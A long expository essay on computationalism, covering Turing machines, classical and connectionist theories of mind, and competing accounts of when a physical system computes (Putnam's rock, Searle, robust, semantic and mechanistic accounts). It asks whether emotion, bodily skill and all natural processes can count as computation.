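# Computationalism and natural computation: can human thought, emotion and bodily behaviour be described as computation?

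## The computational theory of mind and the question of its reach

Computationalism, also called the computational theory of mind, is the view that inner computations explain mental capacities; in human beings, processes in the nervous system would carry out those computations (Piccinini, 2007, *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy*). The theory developed between the 1940s and the 1970s and was the orthodox view in cognitive science for many years. It has more rivals now, but the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry *Computational Theory of Mind* still describes it as one of the most influential and most contentious approaches to mind and brain.

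According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind*, the common phrase "the computer metaphor" is misleading for two reasons. Computationalists hold that the mind is literally a computing system, not just that it resembles one. And a computing system need not be a programmable, general-purpose machine like a laptop, so computationalism can be true even though nobody can load new software into a brain.

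How much of the mind the theory covers is less settled. It began with calculation and logical reasoning, which are easiest to compare with what a machine does. But people also get frightened, stay gloomy for a week and catch balls, and it is far from obvious that any of this is computing. The answer depends heavily on what "computing" means, and the most exact definition available dates from 1936.

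### Turing machines and computable functions

In that year the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, now known as a Turing machine. It has a tape divided into squares, each holding one symbol from a finite alphabet. A head scans one square at a time. The machine is always in one of a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and scanned symbol, a table of rules specifies which symbol to write, which way to move and which state to enter next.

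The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Turing Machines* describes a machine with two states. It starts on a tape where every square reads 0. In the first state it leaves the 0 alone, moves one square right and enters the second state. In the second state it writes a 1, moves one square right and returns to the first. It produces 0 1 0 1 0 1 for ever.

A slightly larger table does addition. A row of 1s stands for a number, with one more stroke than the number, so four strokes mean 3 and five mean 4. To add 3 and 4, the machine starts at the left end of a tape that reads 1111 0 11111. It erases the first stroke, then moves right to the 0 and replaces it with a 1, which joins the two rows into one row of nine. Then it returns to the left end and erases one more stroke, leaving eight, which means 7. The machine needs no grasp of number to do this, because it just follows its table and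 people read the strokes as numbers.

A function, in the mathematical sense, pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is Turing-computable if some table of rules would lead a machine to the right output for every input, however much time and tape it needed. Many functions are not Turing-computable, including the one that pairs each Turing machine with 1 if that machine eventually stops and with 0 if it runs for ever. Turing also showed that a single "universal" machine can do the work of any other if the other machine's table is written on its tape, an idea that led to the programmable computer.

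The American logician Alonzo Church reached an equivalent result independently, and the Church-Turing thesis is named after both men. In its original sense, the thesis concerns what logicians call an effective method. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997) lists four conditions for one: it consists of a finite number of exact instructions; it yields the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake; a human being could carry it out with only paper and pencil; and it requires no insight or ingenuity. When Turing wrote, thousands of people did such work for a living and were called "computers". According to the thesis, a Turing machine can compute anything that a human computer could work out by an effective method.

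That claim is about clerks, but writers on the mind have often stretched it to cover brains and machines in general. The philosophers Paul and Patricia Churchland wrote in 1990 that a standard digital computer, given the right program and enough memory and time, "can compute any rule-governed input-output function". An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* quotes this as a typical misreading. The function about stopping machines is a counterexample, since it follows a clear rule but no digital computer can compute it. Piccinini uses the philosopher Jack Copeland's term "Church–Turing fallacy" for the underlying mistake, which is to infer that the mind must compute because the brain is a mechanism and the thesis is true. Before applying the thesis to a process, one has to show that the process is a computation, and Piccinini argues that for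 the brain only empirical study can show this.

### From logic gates to neural networks

In 1943, Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts made the first attempt to describe the brain with this mathematics. They treated each neuron as a logic gate, a unit that is either on or off and whose output depends on its inputs through a logical operation such as "and" or "or". They held that every neural activity is a computation and that every mental activity can be explained by some neural computation. Piccinini judges the theory biologically implausible even by the standards of its day, but the gates became the building blocks of digital computers.

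Hilary Putnam brought the idea into philosophy in the 1960s as functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain role in a system. Pain, for instance, would be the state that injury causes and that leads to wincing and a wish for relief. Putnam suggested that these roles are those of the states in a machine table that gives only probabilities for the next state. The proposal covered sensations such as pain and emotions such as fear as well as beliefs. It also didn't require any particular material, so a Martian made of silicon could be in pain if its states were organised in the right way.

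In 1972, Ned Block and Jerry Fodor objected to this view because a machine table has a finite number of states, while a person can in principle think an unlimited number of thoughts. People who can think one thought can also think related ones. For example, anyone who can think that John loves Mary can think that Mary loves John, which is hard to explain if each thought is a single state without parts. In 1975, Fodor proposed that the mind has a language of thought, an inner system of symbols that combine into sentences. On his account, the mind transforms these sentences by rules that depend only on the symbols' form. Logicians had already shown that such rules can lead from true premises to true conclusions, so Fodor could explain how a physical mechanism might reason soundly. This is the core of classical computationalism, which takes thinking to be symbolic computation, the step-by-step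 manipulation of discrete symbols by explicit rules.

The remedy narrowed the theory's scope. Putnam's version was about mental states in general, while Fodor's, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, is about beliefs, desires and other attitudes towards a proposition. Fear that the bank will fail might fit Fodor's theory, as an attitude to a sentence, but a racing heart or a black mood has no obvious place in it.

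In 1982 David Marr, who worked on vision, distinguished the three levels of explanation that the field usually uses. The top level is the task, meaning what the system works out and why that suits its surroundings. The middle level is the representations and the procedure, and the bottom level is the physical parts. For the adding machine, the task is to find a sum, the procedure is the steps performed on the strokes, and the parts could be paper and pencil or silicon.

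In the same decade, connectionists described the procedure differently. A connectionist model is a network of simple nodes. Each node adds up the activity reaching it from other nodes, weighted by the strength of each connection, and passes on a value that depends on the total. The network learns by small adjustments to these strengths, and what it has learned is usually spread over many connections rather than stored in one symbol. Such networks did well at modelling perception and movement, where symbolic models had struggled. Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued in 1988 that a network cannot explain the families of thoughts unless its representations have parts that combine like words, in which case it is only a way of building a symbolic system. Some connectionists replied that human thought is less orderly than this argument assumes, and others that it is still worth knowing how a network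 builds a symbolic system. Both sides held that the mind computes, and their approaches overlap more than the dispute suggests, because digital computers can run neural networks and are themselves networks of logic gates.

Computational theorists, including the classical ones, disagreed about which parts of the mind compute. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Computational Theory of Mind* records that Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who built early problem-solving programs, did not explain sensing or movement in computational terms. In 2001 Fodor took nearly the opposite position, arguing that computation explains perception and similar specialised processes but cannot explain general reasoning, in which any belief may be relevant to any other.

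### Four claims that need separate support

When people argue over whether some process "is computational", they may have any of four claims in mind:

1. The simulation claim: a computer can reproduce the course of the process, closely enough for some purpose.
2. The explanation claim: computation explains how the process does what it does.
3. The identity claim: the process is itself a computation.
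4. The sufficiency claim: anything that carries out this computation has the mental state in question.

The simulation claim is the easiest to establish, but it is much less significant than it seems. Meteorologists, for example, can simulate a storm. The equations for moving air mostly have no exact solution, so they use programs that approximate one by repeatedly calculating the state of the air at one moment from its state the moment before. The results are good for a while, until small errors in the starting figures grow and the forecast diverges from the actual weather. Within those limits, the simulation claim is true of storms.

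When someone presses the keys for 3 + 4 on a pocket calculator, its circuits pass through a series of states that ends with a 7 on the display. An engineer could simulate those circuits too, voltage by voltage. Both the storm and the calculator can be simulated, so that cannot be what distinguishes them. Ordinary speech does distinguish them, since people say that calculators compute but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Computation in Physical Systems* (2010) observes, do not say it of rocks and raindrops. The calculator computes because its states correspond to numerals, it moves between them according to the rule for addition, and it was designed to do so. All this would be true even if nobody ever simulated it. The products differ as well, since a simulated calculator delivers a real sum and a simulated storm produces no rain. Storms may still compute, but successful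 weather forecasting does not show that they do. That claim needs an argument about storms and an account of what it takes for a physical thing to carry out a computation.

Piccinini points out a further weakness in the simulation claim. If any approximation counts as a simulation, however loose, then a computer can simulate everything and the claim is trivial. On any stricter standard, the claim is false for some systems, such as those that behave randomly.

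The explanation claim requires more than matching behaviour, because a program may give the same answers as a person by a different process. As an illustration, the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that an atomic bomb would have been enough to kill President Kennedy, but that this does not explain his assassination. A computational explanation of fear would have to describe steps that frightened people actually go through and show that the fear depends on those steps.

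If inner computing explains a mental capacity, there has to be some inner computing. But a process might be a computation without the computation explaining what one wanted to understand. Piccinini therefore makes computationalism depend on two conditions, that neural mechanisms compute and that their computations explain mental capacities.

The sufficiency claim is the boldest of the four, and its general form is computational functionalism, the view that the right computation is enough for a mental state, whatever the material. *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis* (Fitz, 2025) gives a recent version, in which consciousness is a "substrate-free functional property" of computing systems of a certain kind. One can accept the identity claim and reject the sufficiency claim. Every physical computation also has non-computational properties (a calculator has a weight, and its battery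 gets warm), and the sufficiency claim implies that none of these matters to the mental state. Fodor drew a related distinction between computationalism, which is about mental processes, and functionalism, which is about the nature of mental states. A theorist could hold that the processes behind fear are computations but that only something with a living body can be afraid.

### Emotion, bodily skill and natural computing

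An emotion, such as fear or anger, is a fairly brief response to something that matters to the person. When a walker meets a snarling dog, the heart speeds up, attention fixes on the dog, the legs get ready to run, and the walker feels afraid. A mood lasts longer, for hours or weeks, and need not be about anything in particular. An irritable person can find fault with the weather and the neighbours without being irritable about either. A feeling is what an emotion, a mood or a bodily state such as hunger is like for the person who has it, as distinct from what caused the state and what it makes the person do. Affect is the general name for all of these, and the valence of an affect is how pleasant or unpleasant it is. Psychologists dispute the exact boundaries, but these definitions are enough to show that some of the four claims could be true of affect while others are false. A model might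 predict very well how a bad mood changes someone's choices without showing whether the model's computations would feel like anything.

Emotion became a test case for the computational theory of mind partly because the theory's successes were in reasoning. Block and Rey (1998), in *Mind, computational theories of*, describe computation as generalising from arithmetic to deductive logic, then to induction and decision making, all of which already look like reasoning. Emotion doesn't look like reasoning, and some theorists left it out. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports one view that cognition is computation but emotional processes are not.

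Bodily skill raises a different difficulty. A Turing machine takes in symbols and produces symbols, whereas catching a ball starts with light on the retina and ends with muscles pulling on bone. A computational account has to explain how symbols connect to the light and the muscles, if the catch needs symbols at all. The stiffness of a tendon, for example, affects the movement without representing anything. The computational theory describes the whole mind if computation covers such cases, and only part of it otherwise.

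Critics have charged computationalism with ignoring emotion and the body. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy acknowledges that its proponents mostly did, but argues that the neglect was never part of the theory, and cites computer simulations of motivation and emotion from as early as 1963. It adds that every computation needs something physical to carry it out, so computationalism implies attention to the body. The first reply is fair, but a simulation of emotion supports only the claim that emotion can be simulated. The second reply does not show that hormones or tendons take part in the computing, since they might only sustain the part of the body that does it.

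Defenders of a wider theory can also broaden the notion of computation itself. The related term "natural computing" covers three kinds of work. Some researchers borrow methods from nature to solve problems on ordinary computers, for example by breeding solutions through mutation and selection or by copying the way ants find short paths to food. Others use ordinary computers to imitate nature, as in programs that grow artificial plants from a few rules. A third group computes with natural materials, such as strands of DNA whose chemical reactions carry out the steps of a calculation.

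Ant-inspired software is not evidence that ants compute, and a program that simulates plant growth does not show that plants compute, just as a weather forecast does not show that the weather does. DNA computing is different because the chemical process itself is a computation, but chemists chose the strands and arranged the reactions to answer a question. The idea of natural computation that matters for emotion and the body is the stronger one that physical, chemical and biological processes compute without anyone having set them up to do it, with or without symbols.

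## What makes a physical process a computation

The mathematics of Turing machines cannot determine whether a plant or a heart computes, because it deals only with abstract machines. Maley (2023), in *Medium Independence and the Failure of the Mechanistic Account of Computation*, compares it with number theory, which cannot be used to count clouds until someone decides what one cloud is. Likewise, the theory of computation applies to a physical thing only once someone establishes which of its states correspond to which states of an abstract machine.

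Philosophers call the relation between an abstract computation and a physical system that carries it out "implementation". Their accounts of implementation differ greatly, and four test cases illustrate the differences: a rock, a pocket calculator, a stomach, and a neuron that sends electrical pulses (spikes) to other neurons. Nearly everyone wants an account on which the calculator computes and the rock does not. The stomach and the neuron are harder cases, because both are living things with biological functions but computationalists usually want to count only the neuron as computing.

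### The simple mapping account and Putnam's proof

The most permissive account goes back to Putnam's papers of the 1960s. On this "simple mapping" account, a physical system performs a computation if its states can be matched with the computation's states so that, whenever the computation would go from state s1 to state s2, a system in a physical state matched with s1 goes into one matched with s2. Physical systems usually have far more states than the computation does, so the matching normally groups many physical states together, and the account doesn't restrict how they are grouped.

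The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock in the morning sun, whose temperature rises from T to T+1, T+2 and then T+3. A NOT gate is a logic gate that turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so if its output is fed back as its input, it alternates 0 1 0 1. If we match T and T+2 with 0, and T+1 and T+3 with 1, each step of the warming corresponds to a step of the gate, so on the simple mapping account the rock is computing.

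By 1988 Putnam had turned against computational functionalism, and in *Representation and Reality* he made this trick into a general proof. It concerns finite-state automata, which are machines with a finite number of states and a rule for which state follows which. He began with automata that have no input or output and simply run through their states. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, reconstructs the argument roughly as follows:

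1. An ordinary object is never in exactly the same total physical state twice, because radiation and gravity from natural clocks keep changing it.
2. Take a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and divide the time into seven minutes. Let s1 be the collection of all the total states the rock passes through in the first minute, s2 the collection for the second minute, and so on up to s7. Since no total state recurs, these collections do not overlap.
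3. Take an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. In seven steps it goes through ABABABA.
4. Define a new physical state, a, as being in s1, s3, s5 or s7. Define another, b, as being in s2, s4 or s6. Match a with A and b with B.
5. The rock goes through abababa, as the automaton requires. Putnam adds that the changes are causal, since a perfect calculator who knew the rock's state, the laws of nature and everything acting on the rock from outside could deduce each next state.
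6. Nothing in the argument depends on this rock or this automaton. Every ordinary open system, meaning any system exposed to its surroundings, therefore implements every automaton without input and output.

If the right computation is enough for a mind, and a rock performs every computation, then the rock has a mind. Putnam took this as a reason to give up computational functionalism.

Putnam made a weaker claim about automata with inputs and outputs, because a rock lacks the inputs and outputs they require. He argued that any system with the right pattern of inputs and outputs implements every automaton with that pattern. Chalmers gives the example of two machines that output 0 whatever number they receive. One does nothing else, while the other first works out whether the number is prime. By Putnam's argument, the first machine implements the same automaton as the second. Functionalism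 would then reduce to behaviourism, the view that having a mind is only a matter of being disposed to behave in certain ways.

### Searle's observer

In *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, Searle (1990) reached a similar result with a simpler argument. He said the wall behind him was running WordStar, a word-processing program, because some pattern of molecular movements in it had the same form as the program. He argued that the stomach, the liver and the state of Kansas are also digital computers under the textbook definition.

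Searle thought that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall. He relied more on a different argument, which Preston separates from the one about triviality. Searle held that computation is defined by syntax, meaning symbols and rules for changing them, but that being a symbol is not a physical property like mass. A voltage is a 1 only because someone treats it as a 1. Similarly, Searle observed, nature might contain chair-shaped objects, but they would function as chairs only for someone who used or regarded them as chairs. So whether a thing computes depends on an observer, and nobody could discover that the brain is a computer the way people discovered that the heart is a pump.

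Searle found further support in a point that computationalists emphasise, that one could build a computer from silicon, water pipes or trained pigeons. A carburettor can be made of brass or steel, but not of pigeons, because it has to produce a particular physical effect. Computers can be built from anything, and Searle took this as a sign that computation is not in the physics at all.

### Counterfactuals and causes

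Putnam drew up his mapping after the rock had gone through its states. Copeland (1996), in *What is computation?*, defines computing as executing an algorithm and aims to distinguish standard models of a computation from nonstandard ones like Putnam's. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Copeland objects that a legitimate mapping must be set in advance and stay fixed while the computation generates the later states. With Putnam's rock, the person who groups the states does all the computing.

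Copeland and Chalmers also objected that the rock does not support the right counterfactuals, or statements about what would have happened in other circumstances. Chalmers requires that if the system were in a state matched with s1, however it got there, it would go into one matched with s2. Putnam's rock fails this test in two ways. First, a gust of wind at 12:03 might have sent the rock into a state outside both collections. (Putnam's perfect calculator could predict this change only by knowing what would act on the rock during the next minute, which, Chalmers points out, is not information about the rock's present state.) Second, most automata have states that a given run never visits, and nothing in the rock corresponds to those states. Putnam matched only a trace, the sequence of states from one run, and even a videotape of a person's life goes through a matching sequence, although it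 could not have gone any other way.

In the causal version of this account, each physical state must also cause the next. The sunlit rock fails again because the sun warms it, and a rock at the same temperature T would cool in the evening. The calculator meets the condition because pressing different keys would have produced a different sum.

Chalmers then repaired Putnam's argument to see how much of it could be defended. Suppose an object contains a clock, a part that reliably goes through a sequence of states, and a dial, a part that stays wherever someone sets it, such as a mark on a rock. With the dial at 1, we can match the clock's sequence with the automaton's run from its starting state. If that run leaves out some of the automaton's states, we can match the clock's sequence with the dial at 2 to a run that begins from one of them, and continue with new dial settings until every state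 is included. This mapping satisfies every counterfactual about what the object would do if it were in a different state, so any object with a clock and a dial implements every automaton without input. Chalmers concluded that such automata are too simple to describe a mind, because each state has only one possible successor.

Adding inputs allows branching but does not remove the difficulty. A system that records all its inputs and has a dial implements every automaton with the same input-output behaviour. The idle machine would still count as testing for primes with a video camera and a dial attached.

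Chalmers's remedy was a richer type of machine, the combinatorial-state automaton. Its state is a list of separate values, like the squares of a Turing machine's tape, and rules determine each new value from the old ones. A physical system implements it only if each item on the list has its own region of the system and the regions affect one another as the rules require. A system could meet this condition trivially only if every region stored the complete previous state of all the regions. With three regions, the system would triple in size at each step, and after 100 steps it would be about 5 × 10^47 times larger. No object in the universe grows like this, so very few objects implement a complicated automaton of this type.

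Chalmers acknowledged two remaining problems. The exploding systems are still logically possible, and he thought they should not count. The demand for separate regions also seems too strict for ordinary computers, which move data around in memory as they run.

Counterfactuals cause more trouble for claims about experience than for claims about behaviour. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop replied to Chalmers that over a limited period every open system still implements the trace of an automaton's run. Tim Maudlin had already raised a related difficulty, which Chalmers mentions without trying to resolve. If someone cuts an idle connection in a person's brain, some counterfactuals become false, but it is hard to believe that the person's experience changes. Counterfactuals plainly matter to whether a calculator can add, but it is less clear how a change that never takes place could affect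 what someone feels. Anyone who thinks that the right computation is enough for fear needs to explain how it could.

The causal account also implies that everything computes, although each thing performs only some computations. Every object implements the trivial automaton that has one state and stays in it. A stomach has considerable causal structure, so it implements something more interesting. Defenders of the account accept this view, called limited pancomputationalism, and say that which computation a system performs is what has explanatory value. Chalmers replies to Searle that people may choose among several descriptions of an object, but whether a given description fits is objective.

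### The robust mapping account

Anderson and Piccinini, in *Introductory Remarks on The Physical Signature of Computation*, summarise a 2024 book in which they try to exclude the rock altogether. They limit the ways in which anyone may group physical states, and a mapping has to meet three conditions:

1. The system has physical states, belonging to its parts, that match every value of every variable in the computation.
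2. The changes between these physical states match the changes between the computational states.
3. Each physical state carries as much information about the course of the computation as the computational state it matches, and no more.

The rock fails the last condition, which Anderson and Piccinini call physical-computational equivalence. Anyone who knows only that the alternating gate is at 0 can predict a 1 next, but cannot tell whether this is the first 0 or the second. A temperature reading of T shows that it is the first. The temperature therefore carries information that the gate's state lacks, which shows that grouping T with T+2 was arbitrary. In a calculator, by contrast, a circuit might treat any voltage between 4.5 and 5.5 volts as a 1, and learning that the voltage is 4.8 rather than 5.2 would not help anyone predict the result of the sum.

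The same condition defeats the repaired version of Putnam's argument. Kersten (2026), in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, explains that Anderson and Piccinini grade descriptions as weak, robust or strong. A Chalmers-style construction yields only a weak description, in which the states and changes match but the equivalence fails. A strong description also requires that an agent could use the system to compute. *Mapping Robustly Mechanisms Out* (2024), a commentary by Miłkowski with a reply from Anderson and Piccinini, clarifies that usability is optional, so a mechanism too large for anyone to operate could still compute. This matters for natural computation because nobody uses neurons as calculating devices.

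Anderson and Piccinini conclude that not everything computes, even in the limited sense. They hold that cognition involves robust computation, but that neuroscientists have to find its physical signature by experiment. To show that the stomach computes, someone would have to name a computation and show that the chemical states of digestion fall into groups that satisfy the equivalence, not just that digestion has causes and effects.

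Some philosophers doubt that such a strict test is necessary. In *Who's Afraid of Unlimited Pancomputationalism?*, Curtis-Trudel recalls the logician Gottlob Frege's remark that the same heap is one deck and fifty-two cards. Nobody concludes that counting is trivial, because the relevant count depends on the question asked. Perhaps the relevant computational description depends on scientific purposes in the same way. Anderson and Piccinini reply that both counts of the cards are true of real parts of the heap, while Putnam's groupings capture nothing about how the rock works. Their reply seems right about Putnam's rock, but it gives less support to the idea that every science that uses the word "computation" must share one test.

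The robust account also doesn't fully answer Searle, who never denied that patterns are real. He accepted that someone might find events in his brain with the same form as the vi text editor running on his computer, but argued that such a pattern is not yet a computation because computation also requires an interpreter. Most of his opponents use "computation" to mean the pattern itself, so for them it is something to discover. Schweizer, in *Algorithms Implemented in Space and Time*, instead keeps the simple mapping account and accepts that implementation depends on an observer. A serious drawback of Searle's own usage is that an electronic calculator would compute only relative to its users.

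### The semantic account

Another way to exclude rocks is to make meaning part of the definition. On this semantic account, a physical state can be computational only if it represents something, which Fodor put as "no computation without representation". Shagrir, in *The Nature of Physical Computation*, holds that laptops and nervous systems compute because they have semantic properties, and that stomachs, hurricanes and rocks don't compute because they lack them. A neuron would meet this condition if, for example, its spiking rate represented the brightness of a patch of light.

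Supporters disagree about which meanings count. Suppose one of two physically identical people lives among lakes of water and the other among lakes of a different liquid that looks the same. The same brain state represents water in the first person and the other liquid in the second. Externalists conclude that the two brains are in different computational states, so examining a brain would not be enough to find out what it computes. Frances Egan avoids this result by appealing only to mathematical content. On her account, matching mechanisms in the two brains compute the same function, whatever their inputs are about. But she also regards ascribing content as a useful device for explanation, not the discovery of a real property of the states, so her account does little to make computation independent of the observer.

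The semantic account fits the calculator and the brain well, but it relies on a theory of representation that nobody has completed. Some ways of handling representations, such as painting a portrait or recording a speech, are not computing in any ordinary sense. If a state represents whatever it reliably goes along with, then almost every state represents something, and almost every process counts as computation again. The mathematics of computation also doesn't seem to require meaning. The adding machine described earlier would erase and write strokes in the same way even if no one took them for numbers. Colombo's review of *The Nature of Physical Computation* notes that Shagrir himself is open to the possibility that computational properties are not objective.

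### The mechanistic account

Piccinini, Miłkowski and others have tried to define computing without referring to meaning or observers. In *Does Computation Require Representation?*, Piccinini argues that it does not, and appeals to mechanisms instead. A mechanism is a set of parts organised so that their activities produce some result. Some mechanisms also have a function, or purpose. For instance, the purpose of the heart's beating is to move blood, whereas the pigment that makes an iris green has no purpose.

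On the mechanistic account, a physical system computes if it has the function of processing certain variables according to a rule that depends only on differences between parts of those variables along particular dimensions. The rule pairs inputs, and perhaps internal states, with outputs, and need not be written down anywhere in the system. In the calculator, the variables are voltages, and the rule for addition depends on the differences between high and low voltages but not on the circuit's colour or weight. Cogs or water pipes with enough distinguishable states could therefore follow the same rule, which is what Piccinini means by medium independence.

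Something can be built in several ways without being medium-independent. Corkscrews come in many designs, but each has to pull a cork. Rescorla's review of *Physical Computation* gives human digestion as an example of a process that is not medium-independent. A machine could go through a sequence of states with the same form as those in a stomach, but it would not be digesting anything unless it broke down food. The stomach is therefore a mechanism with a function other than computing.

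An appeal to function also allows for mistakes. If a faulty transistor makes the calculator show 8 for 3 + 4, then on the causal account the calculator has correctly implemented some other function, one that pairs 3 and 4 with 8. On the mechanistic account it has miscomputed, because its function was to add and it failed. Engineers talk this way, and so do people who describe a phobia as a false alarm. But to say that a natural system has made an error, we need an account of what the system is for, and evolved systems have no design specification to consult.

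Medium independence has been the hardest part of the account to defend, as the case of neurons shows. Piccinini and Sonya Bahar argued in 2013 that spikes are medium-independent because their rates and timing are similar whether a sight or a sound caused them, and because silicon circuits could produce them too. Maley answers that this similarity concerns what causes the spikes, not which properties the neuron's rule depends on. Silicon copies show only that more than one kind of device can produce spikes, just as more than one kind of device can pull a cork.

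Maley agrees that neurons pass the official test, because the rule relating a neuron's inputs to its outputs seems to depend only on changes in voltage. But many other things pass it too. A cylinder lock takes the pattern of heights along a key as its input, and its output is locked or unlocked. Only the heights matter, so a brass key and a steel key work equally well. Locks also have a function, so by this test they compute. The test could instead require rules that are medium-independent by definition, like those of a computer program, but then no brain would qualify, because the rules neurons follow are not set by definition. A defender might accept that a lock performs a very simple computation, which is far less absurd than saying so of a rock. But then having the function of computing would not be a very special property.

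Other critics think the account doesn't fit the brain because the brain depends too closely on its materials. Chirimuuta (2024), in *The Case Against Medium Independence*, argues that biological cognition saves energy by exploiting the particular properties of its materials at a particular scale, and that a code suited to every scale would not be efficient at any of them. This is a good reason to expect a copy of the brain in other materials to work poorly if it ignores these details. It doesn't show that the copy would perform a different computation, since a mechanical calculator can waste energy and still add correctly. Settling the question for neurons would require knowing which of their properties belong to the computational rule and which only help to carry it out.

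The robust and mechanistic accounts are compatible, and Anderson and Piccinini recommend combining them. Miłkowski, who helped to develop the mechanistic account, is unsure why it is still needed and considers medium independence redundant. Kersten also wonders whether the robust account has made the mechanistic one obsolete. There is a reason to keep both when describing the mind, because the robust account's equivalence condition can distinguish a real pattern from an invented one but does not specify what a pattern is for. Without that, nobody could call a neuron's response an error.

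### What the verdicts mean for emotion and movement

| Account | Rock | Calculator | Stomach | Spiking neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple mapping | Almost any computation | Almost any computation | Almost any computation | Almost any computation |
| Causal | Trivial computations | Addition, among others | Whatever fits its causal structure | Whatever fits its causal structure |
| Robust mapping | No | Yes | No, unless someone finds a robust mapping | Probably, subject to experiment |
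| Semantic | No | Yes | No | Yes, if its spikes represent something |
| Mechanistic | No | Yes | No | Yes for Piccinini, but critics dispute the reason |

The calculator is the only example on which the accounts agree. Digestion counts as computation on accounts that include any causal process, but not on those that require something more. Even on the stricter accounts, other processes in the stomach might qualify, such as the signals of the nerve cells in its wall. In a discussion of Piccinini's post, a reader asked whether simple enzymes would compute under the mechanistic definition. The answer affects how far down into the body's chemistry computation might go.

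The sentence "fear is a computation" therefore makes a different claim on each account. On the simple mapping account, it is trivially true. On the causal account, it is true but uninformative until someone specifies the computation, because digestion and warming rocks are computations too. Supporters of the semantic account have to identify what the states involved in fear represent, and a racing heart may represent nothing. On the mechanistic account, it matters whether the heart speeds up to process a signal or to supply the legs with blood. If it speeds up to supply blood, that part of fear is no more a computation than digestion is, and a device that copied the heart's pattern without pumping anything would not perform its function.

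When a person catches a ball, the neurons that estimate where it will land are good candidates for computing on nearly every account. The tendon that stores and releases energy as the arm moves has the function of delivering force, and a process with the same form that delivered no force would not catch the ball. An engineer may still find it useful to say that the tendon "solves" part of the problem. To claim that the tendon literally computes, the engineer would have to name its inputs and outputs, the rule that connects them, and a reason to think that following this rule is part of the tendon's function.

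## The proposal that all natural processes compute

The computer scientist Gordana Dodig-Crnkovic holds that every process in nature is a computation, whatever its function, a view she calls info-computationalism. If she is right, emotion and bodily skill are computational too, since the release of hormones, the stretching of tendons and the racing of the heart are all natural processes. But her view depends on a very broad meaning of "computation", and her critics doubt that such a broad concept can explain anything.

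### The argument step by step

Two works set out the reasoning most fully: Dodig-Crnkovic, in *Info-computational Constructivism and Cognition*, and a written debate with Marcin Miłkowski, Dodig-Crnkovic and Miłkowski (2023), in *Discussion on the Relationship between Computation, Information, Cognition, and Their Embodiment*. Put together, it runs roughly like this:

1. Information is a difference in one physical system that makes a difference in another.
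2. Computation is information processing, which means any change in such structures. Physical laws govern the changes, so a physical system computes its next state just by following those laws.
3. A living thing is an organised network of these changes, which keeps it alive by enabling it to perceive its surroundings, react and adapt.
4. Cognition is this same life-sustaining activity, and it comes in degrees.
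5. So cognition at every level, from a bacterium to a person, is computation.

The first premise combines two definitions of information. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson called it "a difference that makes a difference", and the computer scientist Carl Hewitt held that one system contains information about another if their configurations are correlated. Dodig-Crnkovic cites the biologist Robert Rosen's example of a tree that anticipates cold weather from the shortening days. Day length makes a difference to the tree, and it carries information about cold because short days regularly come before frost. The same difference can be different information to different receivers, as when a plant uses light for energy and a person uses it to get around. Dodig-Crnkovic therefore treats information as relative to an "agent", and says that a world without agents would contain only potential information.

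She draws on the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela for the third and fourth premises. They described an organism as a system that continually produces its own parts, a process they called autopoiesis, and held that "living as a process is a process of cognition".

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it depends almost entirely on the second, that every physical change is a computation. If that is true, then thinking is a computation, and so are digestion and rusting. The premises about life extend cognition to bacteria and plants, but they don't support the claim that cognition is computation. Cognition could extend that far even if the second premise were false.

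### Three meanings of "computation"

Dodig-Crnkovic and the mathematician Mark Burgin distinguished three senses of "computation". The broadest sense covers any transformation of information or of its representation, including a rock warming in the sun. The middle sense covers only discrete transformations, in which a system moves between separate states. An example is a grid of cells that switch on and off by a rule, even if the cells represent nothing. The narrowest sense covers only symbol manipulation, as when a Turing machine adds by erasing and writing strokes.

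The classical computationalists' claim that thinking is computation in the narrowest sense could turn out to be wrong, but it is much less clear what could disprove the widest claim, that all natural processes compute. The philosopher Vincent Müller (2014) argues in *Pancomputationalism* that anyone who says "everything is x" has no examples of non-x to explain the term with, and so has to say under what conditions something would fail to be x.

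Dodig-Crnkovic had already proposed, in a debate with Müller published as *A Dialogue Concerning Two World Systems* (Dodig-Crnkovic and Müller, 2009), that a process is a computation only if there is a model of it, such as an algorithm, a network layout or any mechanism that makes its behaviour predictable. This condition would exclude a completely lawless process, but nothing that physicists or biologists study, particularly as she later said that statistical regularities count too. When Müller asked why anyone should call all this computing, she answered that it generalises present-day computation from discrete symbols to any manipulation of symbols or physical objects that follows physical or logical laws.

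Marcin Schroeder, one of the commentators on Dodig-Crnkovic's article, thought this kind of generalisation went too far. He asked why we have two words if computation is any change in anything. Computation may well be a kind of change, but a definition has to say which kind.

### Hewitt's actors

A Turing machine is a poor model of the processes in a cell, because it takes one step at a time and is always in one definite state. Dodig-Crnkovic prefers the actor model, which Hewitt and two colleagues published in 1973. Actors are separate computing units, spread out in space, that exchange messages without a common clock. An actor's information about another actor is only as recent as the last message that actor sent, so the computation as a whole is never in a well-defined state. Hewitt considers Turing's model a special case of the actor model.

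Dodig-Crnkovic's everyday example of such a computation is the internet. In a cell, the actors would be the cell's working parts and the messages would be the signals between them. Cells would be actors in an organ, and organisms actors in a social group. She also counts molecules and even elementary particles as actors, arguing that they too can act on their own.

The actor model suits cells in one respect, because reactions in different parts of a cell proceed asynchronously. But a good actor model of a cell would not prove that the cell computes, just as a good weather model does not prove that the weather computes. It is also hard to see how a particle such as an electron could meet Dodig-Crnkovic's definition of an autonomous agent as something that can act on its own behalf.

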